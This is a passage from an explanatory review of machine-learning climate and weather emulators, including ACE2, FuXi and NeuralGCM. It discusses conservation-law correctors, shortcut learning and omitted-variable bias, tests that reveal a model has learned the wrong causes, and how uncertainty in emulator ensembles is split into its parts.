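ACE2 instead corrects its output after every time step, as Watt-Meyer and colleagues describe. It first sets any negative humidity, rain or radiation to zero. It then changes the surface pressure by the same small amount everywhere to keep the total mass of dry air constant. Next, it multiplies the rain everywhere by a single factor so that the change in total atmospheric water equals evaporation minus rain. Finally, it adjusts the amount of water that winds carry into each column so that the column's water budget balances. ACE2 also makes these corrections during training, before the loss is computed.

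ACE2 does not conserve energy. Its developers explain that the energy budget is more complicated and that models such as SHiELD also noticeably fail to conserve energy. After ACE2-SOM gained heat without a physical source when carbon dioxide quadrupled, Clark and colleagues added an energy correction to their later emulators. The correction shifts the temperature by the same amount everywhere at the end of each step. They switched it on only late in training, when the network could already predict the terms of the energy budget well.

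Another method is to steer a diffusion model, which builds a map from noise in stages, by adjusting it at each stage. *WIND* (Aich, Fürst and colleagues, 2026) steered such a model towards the correct total amount of dry air. The model's 14-day forecasts were about as accurate as they were without steering.

### Errors that cancel

A closed budget can contain large errors. Suppose a network's error is +2 in one term of an energy budget and −2 in another. The sum is right, so there is no violation. In squares,

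(2 − 2)² = 2² + (−2)² + 2(2)(−2) = 4 + 4 − 8 = 0.

The two squared errors remain, but the negative cross-term offsets them. Beucler and colleagues derive the general form of this equation in their 2021 paper, and their results agree with it. Enforcing the energy law improved predictions of the sum of heating and moistening in a column, which appears in the law, but did not consistently improve predictions of the separate parts of that sum or of rainfall.

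The same problem affects the response to warming. Conservation of water requires only that global evaporation and rainfall match once the atmosphere has settled. In the present climate, each is about 3.00 millimetres a day. At 3 per cent per kelvin, both should rise to 3.18 after 2 kelvin of warming. A model that keeps both at 3.00 still conserves water, and so does a model that raises both by 14 per cent, as fast as water vapour, to 3.42.

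*Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* shows that an emulator can conserve water and still respond wrongly to quadrupled carbon dioxide. The researchers closed the emulator's water budget in two ways, first by rescaling rain to match evaporation and then by rescaling evaporation to match rain. Both responses were wrong, and the second had the wrong sign. Similarly, a planet with a positive feedback like cBottle's can conserve energy exactly while absorbing far too much sunlight.

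### Where the correction puts the error

A correction has to change some variable, and the choice has consequences. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, added corrections to a version of the weather model FuXi. Let q be the fraction of the air's mass that is water, M₀ the total dry air at the start of the forecast, and M₁ the total at a later step. The dry fraction of the air is 1 − q. Multiplying it by M₀/M₁ everywhere changes the total from M₁ back to M₀, so the corrected humidity q* must satisfy

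1 − q* = (1 − q)M₀/M₁, or q* = 1 − (1 − q)M₀/M₁.

The humidity, q, therefore changes, and here it includes liquid water in clouds and rain. If the model ends a step with 0.02 per cent too much dry air, a q of 0.0100 becomes about 0.0102, which is a 2 per cent change in humidity.

In the dry upper air, where q might be 0.0001, the same formula would triple the humidity. Sha and colleagues therefore correct only the air below the 600-hectopascal level, roughly the lowest 4 kilometres. That layer holds about 40 per cent of the air, so the correction must be about 2.5 times as strong and would raise q from 0.0100 to about 0.0105.

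They chose humidity because they regard it as the source of the violation. This makes sense because their model works on fixed pressure levels. The total mass of air between those levels cannot change, so the dry air mass can be wrong only if the humidity is wrong. But the formula adjusts humidity across the whole globe, including places where it was right. The violations in FuXi were around 10¹⁴ kilograms out of 5 × 10¹⁸, about a tenth the size of the one in my example, so the side effects were probably small.

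Correcting FuXi cut its dry-air violation by 80 to 95 per cent. It also cut the energy violation from the order of 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, to the order of 10⁹ watts. Forecasts for 2020 and 2021 improved as well. Uncorrected FuXi's rain forecasts were about 20 per cent worse than those of HRES one and two days ahead. The corrected version's were only slightly worse up to day three and 5 to 7 per cent better after that.

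Sha and colleagues attribute the improvement in rainfall forecasts to reduced drizzle. Uncorrected FuXi produced light rain over deserts and other dry areas, which made the global total too large. The correction then scaled down the rain everywhere, including where it was right, so training penalised the network for the drizzle. Forecasts of pressure, temperature and wind also improved from about day four. Heat and radiation fluxes improved by only 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, and the forecasts still lost fine detail with time. The forecasts cover at most ten days in the present climate, so they provide no evidence about the response to warming.

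For longer runs, the best evidence is an ablation by Watt-Meyer and colleagues, who trained versions of ACE2 on SHiELD output without some of the constraints. The constraints corrected the totals they were designed to correct and did little else. With neither the dry-air nor the water constraint, the pressure due to dry air varied by up to 20 pascals (about 0.02 per cent) over 1,000 days, and the water budget was off by more than 0.2 millimetres a day at some steps. The dry-air constraint reliably reduced the error in average surface pressure. Neither constraint reliably changed the error in total atmospheric water, which was already small. The water constraint reduced errors in average rain and evaporation in the runs shown, but not in every model the team trained. The geographical patterns of error hardly changed.

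### Correctors can hide a deteriorating network

Chapman, Schreck and Sha, who had all worked on the FuXi study, later found that a correction can make a network worse without anyone noticing. In *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* (2026), they describe further training an emulator of the US atmospheric model CAM6 with a rain correction like ACE2's. Every corrected map closed the water budget to within rounding error, but over 18 rounds of training the correction needed to achieve this grew from 2.4 to 24.1 per cent. The network's uncorrected global rainfall went from 4 to almost 20 per cent too low.

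The rainfall could drift because the corrector scales whatever the network predicts to the total the budget requires. If the budget requires 3.0 millimetres of rain a day, the corrector multiplies a prediction of 2.4 by 1.25 and a prediction of 1.5 by 2, giving 3.0 in both cases. Training scored only the corrected rain, so it could not push the network back towards the right amount. The team did not establish why the rainfall drifted down instead of up.

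Chapman and colleagues fixed the problem by scoring the rain before correction and adding a penalty for the imbalance. The necessary correction fell below 1 per cent within one round of training. In a smaller experiment, they ran all four combinations of the two changes once each, and the drift appeared only in the run with neither change. They have not shown that the problem made the corrected forecasts worse. But they point out that ACE2 uses the same rain correction, and that its published checks come after the correction, which would hide this fault.

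In *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of ACE2 a little further with the corrector on or off, then made forecasts. With the corrector on throughout, dry air drifted by at most 0.06 pascals. With it off throughout, the drift reached 1,332 pascals, and a third of the rainfall values were negative. Yet forecast errors differed little. One day ahead, the corrector reduced temperature errors by 1 per cent and rainfall errors by 2.6 per cent. Three days ahead, it made no difference to rainfall errors, and over 10 and 30 days they were about 2 per cent larger with it.

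The drift of 1,332 pascals in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is far larger than the 20 pascals in Watt-Meyer and colleagues' ablation. Watt-Meyer's group trained their models without the constraint from the start, whereas Zhang's group removed the corrector from a network trained with one. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a network trained with a corrector may well learn to rely on it.

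Zhang and colleagues tested this by turning the corrector off only during the forecasts. After one day, copies of the model trained with the corrector had rainfall errors 60 per cent larger than copies trained without it. They had expected this gap to grow, but at 10 and 30 days the copies trained with the corrector had errors 13 and 16 per cent smaller. They tested only three copies of each kind, so this reversal needs confirmation. Their advice applies whether or not it is confirmed. They recommend that developers score the network's output before correction, and also run the model with the corrector off, so that users can tell what the network itself has learned.

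### Conservation in a warmer climate

Beucler and colleagues appear to have changed their minds about whether conservation helps a network in a warmer climate. In 2019, they tested their networks with the sea 4 kelvin warmer than in the training data. The unconstrained network had a mean squared error of 633, compared with 471 and 496 for the networks with penalties and 567 for the network with a fixed layer. They concluded that physical constraints help networks cope with conditions outside their training data. But in 2021, they wrote that obeying conservation laws "does not guarantee the ability to generalize well" far outside the training set.

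The two statements are compatible. The constrained networks did better than the unconstrained one, but every network's MSE was still roughly three to four times its value in the present climate. The 2019 scores also average over the whole planet. A mid-latitude column of air warmed by 4 kelvin resembles a present-day column nearer the equator, so the training data include similar cases. The warmed tropics have no present-day counterpart. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Physically-Consistent, Data-Driven Models of Convection*, examined the tropics separately and found that constrained and unconstrained networks all failed there. Among other errors, the networks overestimated how much convection moistens the air by a factor of about five.

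The 2019 scores are also weak evidence that conservation itself caused the improvement. The network with the fixed layer obeyed the laws almost perfectly, yet it had larger errors in the warm climate than both networks with penalties. The paper gives one score for each type of network, so some of the differences could be due to luck in training. A few columns with huge errors also dominated the averages.

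In the same results, when the sea warmed, the unconstrained network's MSE rose about fourfold, but its violation of the laws rose about 650-fold, from 458 to 300,000. Researchers can measure the violation without knowing the right answer, so in an unconstrained network it can be a sign of conditions unlike those in its training data. A fixed layer removes the violation, and therefore this sign, but leaves most of the error.

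### Inputs that change less with warming

Changing the network's inputs has helped more than enforcing conservation laws. Suppose tropical air can hold 20 grams of water vapour per kilogram and actually holds 16, so its specific humidity is 16 grams per kilogram and its relative humidity is 80 per cent. After 4 kelvin of warming, the air can hold 26.2 grams. If relative humidity stays at 80 per cent, the air contains 21 grams, which may be more than any example in the training data. A network that receives specific humidity would then have to extrapolate. Using relative humidity instead avoids this because the input is still 80 per cent.

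Beucler and colleagues tried this in 2020, and it significantly reduced the errors in the warm tropics. Some errors remained because convection reaches higher in a warmer climate, but the network's levels were fixed.

A longer study, *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021), used a harder test. It trained networks on an ocean-covered planet 4 kelvin colder than the reference climate and tested them on one 4 kelvin warmer. With ordinary inputs, the mean squared error in the warm tropics rose about tenfold. The researchers then used physical reasoning to transform three inputs: humidity, temperature and the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface. This reduced the error to within about 25 per cent of the error of a network trained in the warm climate.

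This is a large improvement, and it required no warm training data. But the 2020 paper found its transformations by trial and error, with the warm simulation available for checking, and nobody can check candidates against the real climate of 2080. The method also depends on the relation between the transformed inputs and the outputs staying the same, which needs a physical justification for each process. These scores are also only for single steps, and in the coupled tests by Lin and colleagues, most simulations with relative humidity as an input still crashed.

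### What a dynamical core adds

A global correction adjusts one number for the whole planet at each step, so it cannot stop a network from removing air over Asia and adding the same amount over Africa. A dynamical core works locally, calculating how winds carry air, water and heat from place to place. It also links the variables, so that a deep low-pressure system has winds that match it. The core described in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* conserves air, water and energy even while parameterizations are active, which limits the damage a poor parameterization can do.

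If the learned part of a hybrid model gets clouds or radiation wrong, the amount of heat moving around the planet will be wrong even though the core transports it correctly. NeuralGCM's core did not prevent the model from warming too little in the 4-kelvin test.

### How current models score

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set of physical checks for weather models and applies them to ten-day forecasts started on every day of 2020. The checks cover drifts in dry air, water and energy, the loss of fine detail, and balances between variables. In geostrophic balance, for instance, which applies away from the equator, the pressure pattern determines the speed and direction of the large-scale wind. Real winds depart somewhat from this balance, so a good model should depart from it about as much as ERA5 does.

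The table shows results over the full ten days. Drifts in water and energy are relative to ERA5's own trend, and the last column shows how much further the winds were from balance than in ERA5. The ideal value is zero throughout.

| Model | Dry air, % per day | Water, % per day | Energy, % per day | Extra wind imbalance, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | +0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.010 | +0.2 |
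| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | −0.0001 | +0.02 | +0.003 | −0.5 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.18 | −0.002 | +2.1 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.27 | −0.018 | +1.8 |
| FuXi | no humidity data | no humidity data | no humidity data | +28.8 |

NeuralGCM did best overall, although its dry-air score overstates its performance because the calculation used surface pressure from ERA5. GraphCast gained nearly 2 per cent more water than ERA5 in ten days, and Pangu-Weather lost even more. FuXi's winds and pressures were no longer consistent with each other by day ten, perhaps because of noise at the scale of single grid cells. Sha and colleagues chose FuXi for their experiments partly because its forecast scores were among the best, so ordinary accuracy scores can fail to reveal this kind of fault.

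The atmosphere holds about 2.6 billion joules above each square metre of ground, so even an energy drift of 0.01 per cent a day amounts to about 3 watts per square metre, close to the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. HRES, a physics-based model, drifts by that much. Its developers built it to forecast days ahead, where this drift is harmless, but a climate model with the same drift would be useless unless something compensated for it.

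Closer agreement with a physical balance can mean that a forecast has lost real detail. In hydrostatic balance, the weight of the air offsets the upward push of pressure, which links the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature. By day ten, all the learned models were closer to perfect hydrostatic balance than ERA5. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, which removes real variations along with the imbalance. GraphCast, for example, kept realistic detail down to about 320 kilometres after 12 hours but only to about 1,100 kilometres after ten days.

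The checks cannot show whether the water cycle closes, because they leave out rain and evaporation, which the public forecast archive lacks for some models. They also cover only the weather of 2020.

### How much a closed budget should count

Violating a conservation law is strong evidence against using a model for long projections, but obeying one is only weak evidence in its favour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of sound models and 60% of unsound ones keep their energy drift below some limit. Passing this test multiplies the odds that a model is sound by 95/60, or about 1.6, while failing multiplies them by 5/40, or one eighth. If the developers have built the law into the model, sound and unsound models all pass, so passing does not change the odds. ACE2 conserved dry air and water exactly in the same warming test in which it cooled parts of the land.

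Whether a violation counts as a failure depends on what it is compared with. ERA5 breaks these laws too, because each correction towards the observations adds or removes air and water. According to Watt-Meyer and colleagues, its dry-air pressure varies by up to 400 pascals in the early decades and by about 10 after 1979, and its water budget is off by up to 0.5 millimetres a day at some time steps. A network that imitates ERA5 accurately will reproduce such violations. They are less worrying if they average out, as ERA5's water errors nearly do, than if they accumulate. Energy errors are best compared with the forcing being studied. A model that persistently leaks 3 watts per square metre is unfit for showing the effect of a forcing of 4 watts per square metre.

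When a model has a corrector, the size of the correction is the useful evidence, and developers can record it at every step with almost no extra computation. They should report it for both the present climate and the warm simulation. If the correction grows sharply as the sea warms, the network is performing poorly in the warmer conditions, no matter how well the corrected budget closes.

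## Checking that a right answer has the right cause

A model can close its budgets and match the past while responding to the wrong input. *Benchmarking regional thermodynamic trends* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared trends for 1981–2014 in ERA5 with those in 37 runs each of NeuralGCM and the ERA5 version of ACE2. Both models warmed the Arctic faster than the rest of the world, as observed. They also came closer than physics-based models to the observed warming of the tropical upper air, and ACE2 was the most accurate in the middle latitudes. Results for smaller regions were mixed. Both models underestimated the increase in extreme heat in the US Southwest and missed the drying there, but ACE2 reproduced a drying trend in southern South America that NeuralGCM and the physics-based models missed.

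On these scores, ACE2 looks at least as good a climate model as NeuralGCM. A year later, the same group in Chicago held ACE2's carbon dioxide input constant, and the land in its simulations stopped warming.

Matching the record is weak evidence that a network has learned the right causes if it was trained on that record. ERA5 combines the effects of everything that influenced the atmosphere, so a network can learn the trends without learning which influence produced them. Withholding some years from training does not solve this if the influences also changed together in those years.

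### Omitted variables and shortcuts

Over recent decades, carbon dioxide rose, the sea warmed, ozone in the stratosphere declined, and the amount of aerosol (fine particles, many of them from pollution) changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sea warms by 0.4 kelvin while carbon dioxide rises by 60 parts per million, and that the warming of the land, L, follows

L = 1.5S + 0.005C,

where S is the sea warming in kelvin and C is the rise in carbon dioxide in parts per million. The land then warms by 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 kelvin.

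An emulator without carbon dioxide as an input can match this only by multiplying S by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. It then fits the record, but if the sea alone warms by 2 kelvin, it predicts 4.5 kelvin of land warming instead of 3. This is omitted-variable bias, in which the coefficient of one variable includes the effect of a missing variable that changed along with it.

Adding carbon dioxide as an input creates a different problem, because any coefficients b and c for which 0.4b + 60c = 0.9 now fit the record equally well. They include b = 0 and c = 0.015, which make land warming depend on carbon dioxide alone. This is a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray images from several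 hospitals but did badly on images from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there. They add that more data of the same kind does not remove such shortcuts.

Carbon dioxide levels can also indicate the year, which is why Henn and colleagues left them out of AIMIP. The yearly average was about 363 parts per million in 1997, lower in every earlier year of the record and higher in every later one. A network can therefore use that number to identify the year in which one of the strongest El Niños on record began.

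Four checks can reveal these problems.

### Freeze one input

The researcher runs the model through the historical period twice, the second time with one input held constant. The difference between the runs is the part of each modeled trend that comes from changes in that input. Physics-based models with the same input held constant give an estimate of how large that part should be.

Watt-Meyer and colleagues tried this in 2024 on the version of ACE2 trained on SHiELD, holding carbon dioxide at its 1940 level of 307 parts per million. The stratosphere correctly stopped cooling, but much of the warming near the surface also disappeared, mainly over land at high latitudes, even though the sea in the simulation was still warming. They had no SHiELD run with constant carbon dioxide for comparison. Clark and colleagues later made one, with the concentration fixed at its 1979 level, and confirmed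 the fault. The emulator's global air temperature rose by only about 0.3 kelvin from 1980 to 2020, clearly less than SHiELD's.

*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* contains the most thorough test so far. The Chicago group ran the ERA5 version of ACE2 37 times with rising carbon dioxide and 37 times with the concentration fixed at its average over the training years. Neither the land nor the tropical upper air warmed when carbon dioxide was fixed. Physics-based models still produced about two thirds of their land warming (0.60 of 0.90 kelvin) without rising forcings. ACE2 therefore got its accurate temperature trends in the earlier comparison from the wrong input.

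The two experiments do not match exactly, because the physics-based runs also held ozone and aerosols constant, which ACE2 does not take as inputs. This could explain a modest difference in the results, but hardly the gap between two thirds of the warming and none.

ACE2 did better on the winds over Europe. In summer, the trends in north-south wind form a wave-like pattern across the North Atlantic and Europe. After the freeze, ACE2 kept 31 per cent of this pattern on one measure and 68 per cent on another, compared with 31 and 69 per cent in the physics-based models. The match is probably less exact than these figures suggest, because all the models made the pattern much too weak and percentages of a small trend are unreliable. Still, the result shows that a model can get the cause wrong for one variable and reasonably right for another.

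If holding an input constant shrinks a trend far more, or far less, than it does in physics-based models, that is evidence against the model. A trend that vanishes completely can be suspicious even when that input is its main cause. ACE2's stratospheric cooling disappeared when carbon dioxide was held constant, but ozone loss caused part of the real cooling. ACE2 does not receive ozone as an input, so it had apparently learned to produce ozone's share of the cooling from carbon dioxide too.

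### Vary one input alone

The reverse experiment changes one input and keeps the rest constant. AIMIP's historical simulations come close to this, because sea temperature and sea ice are the only inputs with a long-term trend. The stratosphere is a good place to look for errors in such a run. Extra carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, mainly by radiating more heat to space. Losing ozone also cools it, because ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the air. Sea temperature affects the stratosphere much less, so an emulator given only the trends in sea temperature and sea ice should simulate very little cooling there.

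Most of the AIMIP models cooled the stratosphere anyway, much as ERA5 does. This would improve their scores on an ordinary accuracy test, but it looks like omitted-variable bias. In the invented example, suppose that the sea has no effect on the stratosphere and that each part per million of carbon dioxide cools it by 0.01 kelvin. An emulator without carbon dioxide as an input would learn 0.01 × 60/0.4 = 1.5 kelvin of cooling for every kelvin of sea warming. NeuralGCM cooled the lower stratosphere too much in the 4-kelvin test, as one would expect if it had learned a relation of this kind.

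ACE2.1 hardly cooled the stratosphere, which is an error against ERA5 but close to the right response to its inputs. This is only weak evidence that ACE2.1 handles the stratosphere correctly, because it also hardly warmed the land and may respond too weakly to the sea.

A model can predict a change in the right direction for the wrong reason. When carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, the air at first loses less heat by radiation, so rainfall should decrease slightly. In ACE2-SOM it decreased by almost 1 millimetre a day, about ten times as much as in physics-based models. Clark and colleagues traced most of the drop to the corrector that balances the water budget. The emulated air gained water vapour far too quickly, and the corrector reduced the rain to compensate.

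Researchers also use this method to map which parts of the ocean affect the planet's energy balance. *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (2025) did so with a small emulator that represents sea temperature by 20 patterns. Changing the patterns one at a time gave an average response similar to other recent studies. But the response of the variance depended on how the team had trained the emulator's random component, so that part of the result was unreliable.

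This check counts against a model if altering an input changes a predicted quantity that the input cannot affect, or if a change in the prediction comes from a corrector instead of the simulated physics.

### Compare the training years with the years after them

If a network has memorised the record, its skill should drop where the training data end. The quasi-biennial oscillation is well suited to this test. About 20 kilometres above the equator, the wind reverses from westerly to easterly and back roughly every 28 months, and its speed changes by up to 40 metres per second. Waves rising from the weather below drive the reversals. Where they break, they push the air in the direction they are travelling. Each new wind direction starts high up and moves down. Because the sea surface does not set the timing, a model cannot work out the phase from sea temperature and has to simulate the oscillation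 itself.

That is difficult for every kind of model. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability* (Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues, 2025) found that neither ACE2 nor NeuralGCM could do it. ACE2's winds varied by about the right amount but without a regular period, and NeuralGCM's tended to stay either easterly or westerly, often depending on the wind at the start. Some physics-based models had the right period, but they all made the oscillation too weak. One reason for the learned models' failure may be that they were trained on forecasts of only hours or days. ACE2 also has only one layer for the whole stratosphere, so it can't represent winds descending through it.

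cBottle-1.3 seemed to have solved the problem. Its winds correlated with ERA5's at 0.98 from 1980 to 2014, the end of its training data. From 2015 to 2024, the correlation was −0.1. Because its snapshots are independent, cBottle cannot carry an oscillation forward from one month to the next. The Chicago group concludes that it recognised the pattern of sea temperature for each month and retrieved the stratospheric winds that had accompanied it. Leaving out carbon dioxide had therefore not removed every clock, because the pattern of sea temperature could also identify the date.

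Land temperature gave the opposite result, which shows that a model can memorise one variable without memorising them all. cBottle's detrended yearly values correlated with ERA5's at 0.78 in the training years and 0.87 afterwards, although its average in the later years was too cold. Sea temperature influences land temperature from year to year, so the relation between them held after the training years.

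A sharp loss of skill just after the training period ends counts against trusting the model for that variable. The test years have to come after the training years, or the check may miss the problem. ACE2's withheld decade, 2001–2010, lies between two training periods. Rucker and colleagues found similar temperature trends inside and outside that decade, but this did not show how much ACE2 relied on carbon dioxide.

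### Check that linked variables change together

A model that has learned each trend separately may fail to preserve the physical links between them. For example, the southern jet stream depends on the temperature contrast between the tropics and the pole. Since 1981, this contrast has increased in the upper air in the southern summer, and the jet has moved towards the pole. Passing weather systems help to move it by carrying momentum polewards.

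The AIMIP study measured the shift by comparing wind trends on the two sides of the jet. In ERA5, the wind on the polar side gained 2.7 metres per second relative to the other side over 34 years, and the temperature contrast grew by 0.84 kelvin. Most of the emulators also moved the jet towards the pole, but the temperature contrast did not increase in ACE2.1 and ArchesWeatherGen. These two emulators may have learned to associate the jet's position directly with sea temperature.

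This evidence is weaker than the land-warming result. Across the physics-based simulations, the correlation between the jet shift and the temperature contrast was only 0.39, so the contrast accounts for about 15 per cent of the differences in the shift. The contrast also grew by 1.55 kelvin in those simulations, nearly twice as much as in ERA5. If a model's jet shifts without a change in the contrast, that is a reason to investigate the model, but it is not enough on its own to reject it.

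The emulators did better on the link between humidity and warming in the tropics. Simulations with more moistening near the surface also warmed more in the upper air, with a correlation of 0.50 in the emulators and 0.60 in the physics-based models. Neither group reproduced the drying that ERA5 shows before the mid-1990s. Other reanalyses do not agree on that drying, and it may be an artefact of how ERA5 combines observations, so a model that does not match it may be right.

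The check is most useful for variables that theory links closely. If one changes in every run and the other does not, the model has probably learned the trend without the process behind it.

### Training on forcings that vary separately

The most direct remedy is to train on data in which the causes do not change together. Clark and colleagues produced such data with SHiELD runs that combined a steadily warming sea with random carbon dioxide levels, holding each level for 30 days so the stratosphere had time to adjust.

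To test whether these data made the difference, the team trained some emulators with them and some without, each on 90 years of data in total. The emulators trained without them still did fairly well when carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level, probably because their training included several settled climates. They failed in harder tests, such as a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In that test, the emulators trained with these data closely followed SHiELD's energy flows, including the extra sunlight that reached the sea as cloud decreased. Holding carbon dioxide at its 1979 level is therefore too easy a test to show on its own that a model has separated the causes.

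Excluding the initial months of adjustment, the new simulations cover 45 years in total, little more than half the length of one of SHiELD's 81-year historical runs. Separating a single gas from sea temperature therefore takes relatively little simulation. Methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols would also have to vary independently, and aerosols differ from place to place. Clark and colleagues leave open how to design training data for all of these.

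Their ocean warmed uniformly, so a network could not learn from it to distinguish the effects of one region from those of another. Gavin Schmidt describes near-random sea temperatures that would make this possible because they vary in complex patterns at many scales. They would not have to be realistic, because a physics-based model can compute the atmosphere's response to any pattern. He thinks the unusual simulations this requires are feasible. *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* similarly suggests training emulators on simulations with single warm or cold patches of ocean.

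All of these methods need a physics-based model, since nobody can rerun the past with different carbon dioxide. Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, propose a way round this called ReRoute. They always give the network the same reference concentration, C₀, and add the effect of the actual concentration, C, from a physical formula:

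prediction = G(x, C₀, z) + Γ(C₀, C).

G is the network, x is the present state of the atmosphere, and z is the other inputs, such as sea temperature. Γ is the immediate radiative effect of changing the carbon dioxide concentration from C₀ to C. The network then trains a little further on its original data. Carbon dioxide can now affect the prediction only through Γ and the atmospheric changes that follow.

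ReRoute reduced the error of one of Clark and colleagues' emulators that had not been trained on random carbon dioxide. The error fell by 32 per cent in the random test and by 18 per cent after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, but rose slightly, from 0.031 to 0.033, when carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level. The reductions are useful for a method that needs no new simulations.

The result for the ERA5 version of ACE2 is harder to interpret. With ReRoute, freezing carbon dioxide at its 1940 level no longer cooled most of the globe relative to the run with rising carbon dioxide. But ReRoute largely guarantees a small difference between the two runs, because the network itself no longer receives the changing concentration. The difference would also be small if neither run warmed. The method also does not prevent the network from attributing the effects of ozone or aerosols to the sea.

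### Whether a predictor needs the right mechanism

An accurate predictor does not need the right mechanism as long as the correlations it relies on persist. The pneumonia network, for example, worked in the hospitals that supplied its training data.

The invented example shows when the reply fails. The table gives the land warming, in kelvin, from the correct formula and from the two faulty emulators, which both fit the record perfectly.

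| Future change | Correct formula | Emulator without carbon dioxide | Emulator that uses only carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea +0.4 kelvin, carbon dioxide +60 parts per million | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sea +3 kelvin, carbon dioxide +300 parts per million | 6.0 | 6.75 | 4.5 |
| Sea +0.4 kelvin, carbon dioxide unchanged | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the second row, sea temperature and carbon dioxide still rise together, but in a different proportion than in the past. That change in proportion alone produces errors of 0.75 and 1.5 kelvin. In the real atmosphere, the correlation between ozone and carbon dioxide has already reversed. Ozone declined for much of the training period as carbon dioxide rose, but it is now slowly recovering while carbon dioxide keeps rising. A model that attributes ozone's past effects on the stratosphere and the southern jet to carbon dioxide or sea temperature will project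 those effects in the wrong direction.

Even some questions about the past require the right mechanism. For example, estimating how much of the land's warming would have happened without the rise in carbon dioxide requires the run with carbon dioxide frozen, which ACE2 gets wrong.

Users can often tell from the scenario, though not from historical scores, whether a correlation will last. In the example, carbon dioxide rose by 150 parts per million for each kelvin of sea warming. A user can calculate the same ratio for the training data and for the scenario of interest, and do the same for ozone and aerosols. If the ratios differ a lot, a model that has failed the freeze test for a variable should not be used to project it.

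## Reading agreement and disagreement in an ensemble

Several models may pass the checks so far, and their projections will still differ. Climate scientists call the disagreement among the simulations in an ensemble its spread. Spread combines the effects of chance with differences between models, and it leaves out any error that all the models share, so it is not a reliable error bar.

### Separating chance from disagreement

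*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, by Jacob Landsberg and colleagues at Boston University, splits the variance of a climate variable into three parts:

total variance = internal variability + model uncertainty + forced variability.

Estimating internal variability, model uncertainty and forced variability takes several models with several runs each, all given the same sea temperatures. Runs of one model differ only by chance, so their variance in a given month measures internal variability. The variance between the models' averages in that month measures model uncertainty. Forced variability is the variance over time of the average across all runs and models, and in monthly data it is mostly the seasonal cycle.

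Here is an invented example with two runs of each of two models, for two months. The numbers are temperatures in kelvin relative to each model's long-term average.

| | Model A, run 1 | Model A, run 2 | Model B, run 1 | Model B, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | −6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| July | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Runs of the same model lie 1 kelvin either side of their average, so internal variability is 1. The model averages are −5 and −3 in January and 5 and 3 in July, so model uncertainty is also 1. The monthly averages across both models are −4 and 4, with a variance of 16. The three parts add up to 18, the variance of all eight numbers.

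When each model has only a few runs, the estimate of model uncertainty includes some chance variation. An average over n runs retains 1/n of the internal variability, I, so the measured model uncertainty is on average M + I/n, where M is the true value. Two identical models with five runs each would therefore appear to disagree.

Landsberg and colleagues compared five of the learned models in AIMIP with five physics-based models. They left cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 out of the main comparison, partly because each model's runs varied far too little. The table shows their results for monthly land temperature, in square kelvin. The last column is the measured model uncertainty minus a fifth of the internal variability, following the formula for five runs.

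| Ensemble | Internal variability | Model uncertainty, measured | Model uncertainty, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, 1979–2014 | 2.84 | 2.18 | 1.61 |
| Learned, 1979–2014 | 2.37 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Learned, 2015–2024 | 2.29 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Learned, sea 2 kelvin warmer | 2.60 | 1.42 | 0.90 |

In the historical period, the physics-based models disagreed three times as much as the learned ones, or about six times as much after the correction. Much of the doubling under 2 kelvin of warming may come from a single model, because the estimate ranged from 0.78 to 1.70 when the researchers resampled the data and left out one model at a time. That model is probably ACE2.1. Its own runs also diverged in the warmer climate, where its internal variability rose from 2.15 to 3.93.

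### Whether the spread has the right width

The probability integral transform, or PIT, ranks an observed value within the ensemble. If 30 of 100 simulated values lie below the observed one, its PIT is 0.3. For an ensemble of the right width, the PIT values of many observations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the ensemble is too narrow, many observations fall near or beyond its edges, so their PIT values pile up near 0 and 1. If it is too wide, the values cluster around 0.5.

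Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12. Landsberg and colleagues therefore use the index

log(12 Var(PIT)),

which is zero when the width is right. If half of the PIT values are 0 and half are 1, the variance is 1/4 and the index is log 3, or about 1.1. If they are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the variance is 1/48 and the index is about −1.4. A positive index thus means too little spread. One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, stating that too little spread gives a variance below 1/12, but the paper defines and interprets the index itself correctly.

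The index can mislead if the ensemble is biased. If every observation were warmer than every simulated value, all the PIT values would be 1, their variance would be zero, and the index would wrongly indicate far too much spread. The distribution of PIT values is therefore worth checking too.

Landsberg and colleagues pool all months, runs and models at each place and rank every ERA5 month within that distribution. This tests whether the models produce the right overall range of conditions, but not whether they get any particular month right, so an ensemble that swapped January and July would pass.

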